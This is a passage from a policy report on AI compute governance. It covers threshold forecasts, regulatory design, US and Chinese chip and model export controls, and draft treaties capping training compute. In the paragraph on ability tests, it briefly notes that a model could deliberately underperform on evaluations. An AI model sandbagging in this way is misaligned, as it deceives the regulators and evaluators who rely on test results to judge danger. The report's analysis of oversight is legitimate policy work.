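| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The figures are cumulative medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. In a test on 2020 to 2023, the model's ranges contained every actual count. This test was easier than a real forecast because the model's main settings came from data that included those years.

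The forecast has held up to mid-2025, which is as far as the public record can test it. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. The count therefore reached the bottom of the forecast's range for the end of 2025 about half a year early. The list also includes Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 as models above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI separately puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Those three models match the bottom of the forecast's range for that threshold. There is no comparable count for 2026, so the range of 51 to 119 remains untested.

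The forecast's assumption that 40% of compute goes to final training runs now looks too high. OpenAI's seem to have taken perhaps an eighth of its compute in 2025. If other developers are similar, the true numbers may be lower than the forecast's medians, unless the world's stock of chips has grown enough to make up for it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method based on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are fairly close for 2026, though both rely on the same database of past models. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so a regulator that treated every modified version as a separate model would count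 more models.

Outsiders are also finding it harder to estimate training compute. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for eight of its 33 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable of their time. Where developers disclose little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and doesn't work for reasoning models. Even the entries it labels "likely" may be wrong by a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

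Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, although frontier training compute had been growing fivefold a year and Colossus 2 alone could pass 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days. Developers may have used their new chips for other work, or they may have stopped disclosing the size of their runs. The European Commission, which receives notifications, should know more about this than any outside researcher.

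### Alternatives to a fixed figure

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Laws that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the figure | Too many models to examine | EU Act and FRONTIER Act bill permit it |
| Lower the figure | Algorithmic progress | EU Act permits it |
| Tie it to the largest model | Constant need for updates | None |
| Add a revenue or cost test | Burden on small developers | California, New York, FRONTIER Act bill |
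| Add a user test | Widely used models with low compute | EU Act, as one factor |
| Test ability directly | Loose link between compute and ability | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary); EU Act, as a second route |
| Regulate the developer | Distillation, experiments, unclear boundaries between models | Partly in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act bill |

The first two remedies would quickly move the threshold in opposite directions. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that kept pace with fivefold yearly growth in the largest runs would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. One tied to a fixed level of ability would instead fall to about 10^25 at the slow estimate of algorithmic progress. At the fast estimate, it would fall to about 3 × 10^22, an amount of computation that the 100 MW site in the earlier example could perform in 12 minutes.

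Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to give early warning of new abilities, it should rise with the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes this view and describes 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard that should rise so that it covers only a few systems. Supervising every model with a known dangerous ability requires a falling threshold, which brings more start-ups and academics under the rules. Cheaper chips bring in more still. Performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so the $70 million training run of 2024 might cost less than $30 million now if rental prices have fallen to match.

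Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold but has kept it at 10^25 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases to its threshold, so the Commerce Department could not lower it if models could be trained to have a dangerous ability with much less compute.

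A threshold tied to the largest model would rise automatically as that model grew. According to the April 2025 forecast, a rule covering new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute would catch a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay steady. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, and one very large training run could exempt all other developers. Models would also drop out of the rule's scope without becoming any safer. Since January 2026, the best openly published models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI, so new frontier abilities can soon be available to anyone.

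Financial tests protect small companies more directly than FLOP thresholds do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training passed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost test would have been the stricter of the two. The revenue tests that California and New York later adopted are easier to check, but they can exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The EU Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users, but a user count misses models that developers keep for internal use.

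Ability tests measure danger much more directly than training compute does, but they can't give a warning before training and are expensive to do well. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. A developer could also choose favourable tests, or a model could deliberately underperform. Results also vary by subject. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra led its overall index and its mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so a threshold on one score could miss a model that was dangerous in another field.

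"Effective compute" is meant to combine the two approaches by adjusting a model's FLOP for better training methods. Researchers disagree on which test to use for the adjustment, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. An easier supplement would be to look for models that score unusually well for their reported compute. Erben and colleagues propose this as a check on false reports, but it would also identify models that had stayed under the threshold through better methods or distillation.

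*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models. It says models change too fast for a legal definition of a frontier model to last, whereas a handful of large firms will probably remain important for years. It compares the task to macroprudential regulation, in which financial supervisors watch for risks to the whole system as well as to individual banks. A rule based on a company's total AI spending would cover its teacher models, experiments and internal systems, and regulators would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. But a large firm's harmless products might come under the same rules as its most dangerous ones, unless the law set duties by risk.

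No law has gone that far. The Californian and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act bill put duties on the company, but only if it has a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Dropping that condition for companies with very high AI spending would cover many of the capable models that large firms can now build below the threshold through distillation and reasoning training. It would not cover a small company that built a dangerous model from someone else's published weights or outputs. A regulator would probably discover such a model only by testing it after its release.

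## How do countries control computing power across borders?

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and many other countries. Since November 2026, it has also required a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The controls are meant to protect national security, and they have limited compute in China far more than they have held back its best models.

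### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because it does twice as many operations on half as many bits. This avoids a weakness of the reporting rules, which count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. The export control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some chips with a lower TPP but high performance for their area.

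Whether a buyer can get such a chip depends mostly on where the buyer is based. BIS normally reviews licence applications for China and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes with a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates. BIS repeated this rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but the US also claims legal authority over goods made abroad with American technology. That authority still applies when a chip is resold, so a Malaysian firm that wants to resell one to China needs the same permission as Nvidia.

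BIS has revised the controls several times because each version left a way around it.

| Rule | What it added | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | A test of performance alone; licences for 43 countries and for Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Chinese firms rented chips abroad, and Huawei bought foreign memory |
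| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese designers could order chips through intermediaries |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip factories on who designed a chip | Renting abroad |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent to Chinese firms | Renting inside the United States |

The 2022 rule tested the speed of a chip's links to other chips because large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but had slower links. The 2023 revision replaced the link test with a performance density test and covered more countries to stop resale through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The next change targeted China's own chip industry. It added eight entries to the control list, covering memory, equipment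 and related software, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

### The framework that set national ceilings

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to require export licenses for AI chips almost everywhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into three groups and capped chip imports for most countries.

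| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany, the UK and Taiwan | No national ceiling |
| Tier 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of denial |

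At one kilowatt per chip, 50,000 H100s would fill half of the 100 MW site in the earlier example. Used together to train one model, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The ceiling would therefore have allowed a Tier 2 country one training run at the frontier of the time, but not a site close to the size of today's largest.

Several exceptions let countries import more chips than the ceiling allowed. A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's ceiling to about 100,000 H100s. A company that met strict security conditions could become a "national validated end user" and import up to 320,000 H100s into one country by the end of 2027, on top of the national allowance. Large cloud companies from the United States and Tier 1 countries could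 get a broader approval, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing in Tier 1 countries or the United States and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

The US AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a national compute cap than any other government measure, although it limited imports of chips under US export controls, not what anyone could train with them. It also placed controls on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

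Nvidia objected that the ceilings would push buyers towards Chinese chips. The European Commission disliked that the rule put some EU members in Tier 1 and others in Tier 2. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the administration said the framework stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations. The rule was complex, but it addressed the growing trade in rented chips, and BIS had no replacement ready.

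BIS issued guidance the same day, warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips in any country risked violating US law, and that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The older controls on China stayed in force. BIS did not formally repeal the framework until November 2026, but no country ever had to stay under a ceiling, so there is no evidence on how well one would have worked.

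### Two governments now decide what China can buy

The United States loosened its policy on direct sales in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above the limit.

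The seller must certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that its shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and five other countries. Chinese companies that want the same chips for a site outside China still face a presumption of denial.

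The limit of half of US sales depends on American demand, so it could permit very large exports. The tabloid report *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (RadarOnline, 2026) cites records released by a House committee chairman that show Commerce approved 879,868 chip exports between December 2025 and May 2026. If most of these were H200s, they would provide nearly as much compute as Colossus 2. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives an allowance of up to 100,000 chips for each approved company, and *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists ten such companies. Together, these figures imply a maximum of one million chips, which is roughly consistent with the number of approved exports.

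Far fewer chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing also controls imports and wants its companies to buy domestic processors. It approves H200s case by case, and James reports that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have each received only about 10,000. Financial Express, citing Reuters, says another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. That figure may be too high, unless Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters, because its licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October were $2.4 billion, or only $4,000 a chip for 600,000 chips.

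In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. The US rule hasn't changed, so shipments could resume unless Congress acts.

### From selling chips to renting them

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became top-ten importers of AI chips as exports to China fell. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but it was unclear whether that included chips the Chinese company only rented.

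Under the remote-access rule of November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That threshold equals about 750 H100s, or less than one megawatt of computing. The total includes "linked" data centres that pool their work, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

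The rule also applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that starts renting to Chinese firms above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. A supplier must ask what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't answer, BIS will presume the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos a website suggests, if the parties report it.

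The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and to the United Arab Emirates. It exempts approved companies in the Emirates, and American companies in the other five countries if the exporter reports the shipment. These provisions bring back part of the abandoned framework without its ceilings, so BIS can decide how many chips each country may import without announcing a limit.

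BIS also states that the 2023 rule already covered chips exported mainly for a Chinese renter's use, and invites companies that read the rule differently to report their own violations. This is surprising. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority to regulate such services. A data centre that challenged the rule in court would have a reasonable argument.

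The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found in May 2026 that there were no limits on how much such customers could rent, even of the newest chips, and that cloud companies did not publish how much these customers rented. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use directly, but it has not become law.

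### What Congress may add

Three further measures could become law within weeks as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last of the committee leaders whose agreement was needed had agreed to include them, though neither chamber had passed the final bill.

- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China. The version introduced in the House would make Commerce notify Congress 30 days before it approved certain licences.
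- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track which country their chips are in.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on the equipment that China uses to make its own chips, including machines from ASML.

The 30-day review would give Congress only a weak check on chip exports. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that Congress would have to enact a joint resolution to block a licence. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. A separate Senate proposal to ban exports of the most powerful chips outright would not have this weakness.

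The location requirement could make more difference, because sellers now rely mostly on paperwork to know where a chip ends up. A later section covers how well a chip's location can be verified. Importing countries can also ask for information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

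*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the push for the bills to reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, which faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

### From chips to models

In June 2026, the United States imposed its first export control on finished AI models. BIS sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item even if no general rule requires one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The stated concern was that users might get around the safeguards against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in an essay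 for Lawfare that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time.

The Commerce Department gave selected partners access before it lifted the order. The reasons for the order remain disputed. Critics saw it as an overreaction or an attempt to punish a company that had quarrelled with the Pentagon. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability.

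The legal basis is doubtful for much the same reason as with rented chips. The models stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, and foreign users received only the models' answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this was an "export", since BIS has said that potential access to controlled information doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce could perhaps have added the models to its control list instead, but in November the remote-access rule deleted the framework's unused control on model weights.

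Commerce can still send another letter, and Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that a White House official expects to use export controls again on companies that do not "cooperate". Companies therefore can't tell in advance which models might need a licence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that it is unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments, because the administration's testing framework is unpublished. The June letter didn't limit training compute, though a longer ban could have slowed Anthropic's research by locking out foreign staff.

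China's commerce ministry published a draft list of export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American letter blocked that kind of access. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Since China's best-known models are open,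 the draft may matter more for chip-cluster designs and unreleased systems than for the models that foreigners use now.

### How much compute does China have?

China has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts the Horinger site, one of China's largest for AI, at about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the site to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

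China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the main constraint. In Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei, the immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule restricted. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these figures suggest that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much compute. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

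These figures are much lower than Huawei's 6% share of world chip production in 2025, presumably because Huawei could still use foreign memory bought before the controls. They are strong evidence that controls on memory and equipment work, since China has every reason to make more chips but has so far struggled to.

The controls on finished chips have been evaded more. A 2025 report by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling. If most of those 140,000 chips were as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would have exceeded that of the whole Horinger site.

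The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is at least as uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know this amount unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. Counts of chips in China understate what Chinese developers can use because they leave out compute rented abroad.

Beijing is also partly responsible for the shortage. It could relieve some of it by admitting more H200s, but has chosen to protect demand for domestic chips instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would add more computing power than China could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. The US Commerce Department has approved 880,000, nearly a third of that number.

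### Have the controls made Chinese models worse?

The effect on model quality is smaller and harder to see. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more and better chips. That slightly overestimated China, whose open models still trail the best closed ones by about four months.

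DeepSeek is the usual example of how a developer can do well with limited compute. Its V3 model of December 2024 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the earlier formula:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company used 2,048 H800s for less than two months, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its engineers wrote specialised code to work around the chip's slow links. The case shows that the 2022 rule left a gap through which DeepSeek bought fast chips legally, and that good engineering then reduced the number it needed. It is often cited instead as proof that export controls failed.

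The current rental threshold would not prevent a training run like V3's. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could complete that run in a little over four months, so a foreign data centre could rent a Chinese company enough chips without a licence. The threshold is a much greater obstacle to training a frontier model, because the same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It is easier to switch hardware for serving users than for training, but the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. The software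 for Chinese chips is still buggy and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

The controls may have affected Chinese models even though the gap in quality is small. Nobody knows how good those models would be with unrestricted chips. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and so may stay close behind the leading models even if they could not have built them first. A country with an excellent model but few chips can run fewer copies of it, serve fewer customers and test fewer new ideas.

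The new rental rule may provide better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If Moonshot's releases slow after the February deadline while rivals with their own chips keep their usual pace, that would be some of the clearest evidence so far that limiting the quantity of compute can also hold back the quality of models.

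## What would a hard limit on training compute look like, nationally or by treaty?

A compute cap would forbid training runs above a set size, whereas the rules described so far require developers to report large runs or make it harder to get the chips for them. No country has a cap, and the limits in published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, which would stop all frontier development today. The highest would start at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest run known to the public.

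### A treaty draft in fifteen articles

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of a treaty to stop anyone building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades, and they offer their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

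Articles I and II set out the purpose and definitions. Each country promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Because a developer's intent would be hard to prove, the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Article III gives control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council appoints a director-general to run the technical body that does the daily work. The director-general can change a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council acts by consensus, so neither government can loosen the limits alone, but either could block a special inspection of its own sites. The authors rely on each country's intelligence agencies to make up for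 that. Other countries have little say beyond suggesting amendments, which take effect once the Council agrees to them.

Article IV contains the limits on training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, new training runs are illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs approval in advance and inspectors monitor it.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

To get approval, a developer must disclose its code, data and FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using today's models.

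Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country must bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips for a sudden attempt to build advanced AI. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

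Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because a cap on compute alone would not hold AI abilities steady. Scher and colleagues use the slowest of the estimates given earlier, threefold algorithmic progress a year. Even at that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips within two years to give the same protection, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute required about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Applied research, such as drug discovery, stays legal. If the technical body prohibits a line of research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it.

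### Why the limits are so low

MIRI would rather limit AI models' abilities than the FLOP used to train them, but a model's abilities can be tested only after training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and that scaling laws can't be used to estimate the amount while methods and data keep improving.

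The 10^24 FLOP limit is therefore deliberately well below the frontier. A run of that size cost about $1 million in 2025, and the 100 MW site in the earlier example could finish one in seven hours. The authors expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model. They admit they are gambling that 10^24 FLOP will be too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts.

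The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, which no treaty could withdraw, but a treaty could stop anyone from improving the models much. The later training stages of DeepSeek's R1 used about a fifth of its 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about eight times the limit. This still looks like the weakest of the three limits, because reasoning training can improve a model a lot with little compute. The definitions also leave it unclear whether several smaller runs on the same model count together toward the limit.

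MIRI set the 10^22 FLOP threshold at a level that hobbyists would not cross by accident and at which models had so far seemed harmless. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it, and two years to reach 10^24. Those training times are the main reason for the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find 16-chip clusters.

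Scher and colleagues focused on training because the AI of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They wrote that if AI could do so, governments would have to control its use as well. Their premise now looks outdated. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. A treaty signed now would probably need limits on inference that the draft treaty mostly leaves out.

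### Countries that refuse to join

The draft gives countries a reason to join, since members can buy AI chips and the machines that make them, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the authors would consider banning that too. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, members need not themselves enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others.

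Article XII of the treaty would allow measures up to and including war to stop a forbidden project. A member with credible evidence of such a project would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, it could hack the project to sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and other members agree not to retaliate. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters, and it could still be attacked.

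The use of force is the hardest part of the draft to defend in law. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These show that governments sometimes act this way, but not that other governments would accept it as lawful. The argument for the draft's approach is that states will use force against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty contains, and that written conditions make such force more predictable.

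### Four proposals compared

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He expects it to block a runaway to superintelligence, but not to stop every dangerous system. For the systems it would not stop, he relies on licences and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

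*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and would channel frontier development through a single international body. Miotti also co-wrote an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of chip locks, registers and export rules that could stop training above a chosen size. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling, which experts would revise. A comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten lists that figure as the proposal's strict limit, and is also the source of the numbers for *A Narrow Path* below.

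| Proposal | Banned run (FLOP) | Licensed, reported or monitored run (FLOP) | Banned speed (FLOP/s) | Licensed or monitored speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for existing models | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | None set | None set | None set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
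| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The next table applies the limits on total training compute to some known models, as if developers were training them today.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Allowed | No licence or report |
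| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Banned | Banned | Licence or report |
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5 × 10^26 | Banned | Banned | Licence or report |
| All of Colossus 2 for 27 days | Just over 10^27 | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The 10^27 FLOP cap in two of the proposals would therefore not have stopped any publicly known model, but it would stop a training run that the largest sites can already complete within a month. The speed limits in those proposals could matter sooner. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to a whole cluster, it is much stricter than the cap, because it allows about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation would need four years to repeat Grok 4's training.

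Aguirre's speed limit applies to the AI system that produces an output, not to the data centre that houses it. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define that system by tracing every computation that could have changed a given answer. A data centre could therefore serve millions of separate users without breaking the limit, but thousands of copies working together on one problem might break it. The same method counts a teacher model's training towards any student model that learns from it, which closes a gap in the EU's rules. A limit defined this way would be much harder to audit than a count of chips and hours, because an inspector would need to know where all the training data came from.

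Aguirre would begin in the United States. The executive branch would ask every company that does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and would warn other governments that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency that could lower the cap as methods improved, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

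### National bills and company plans

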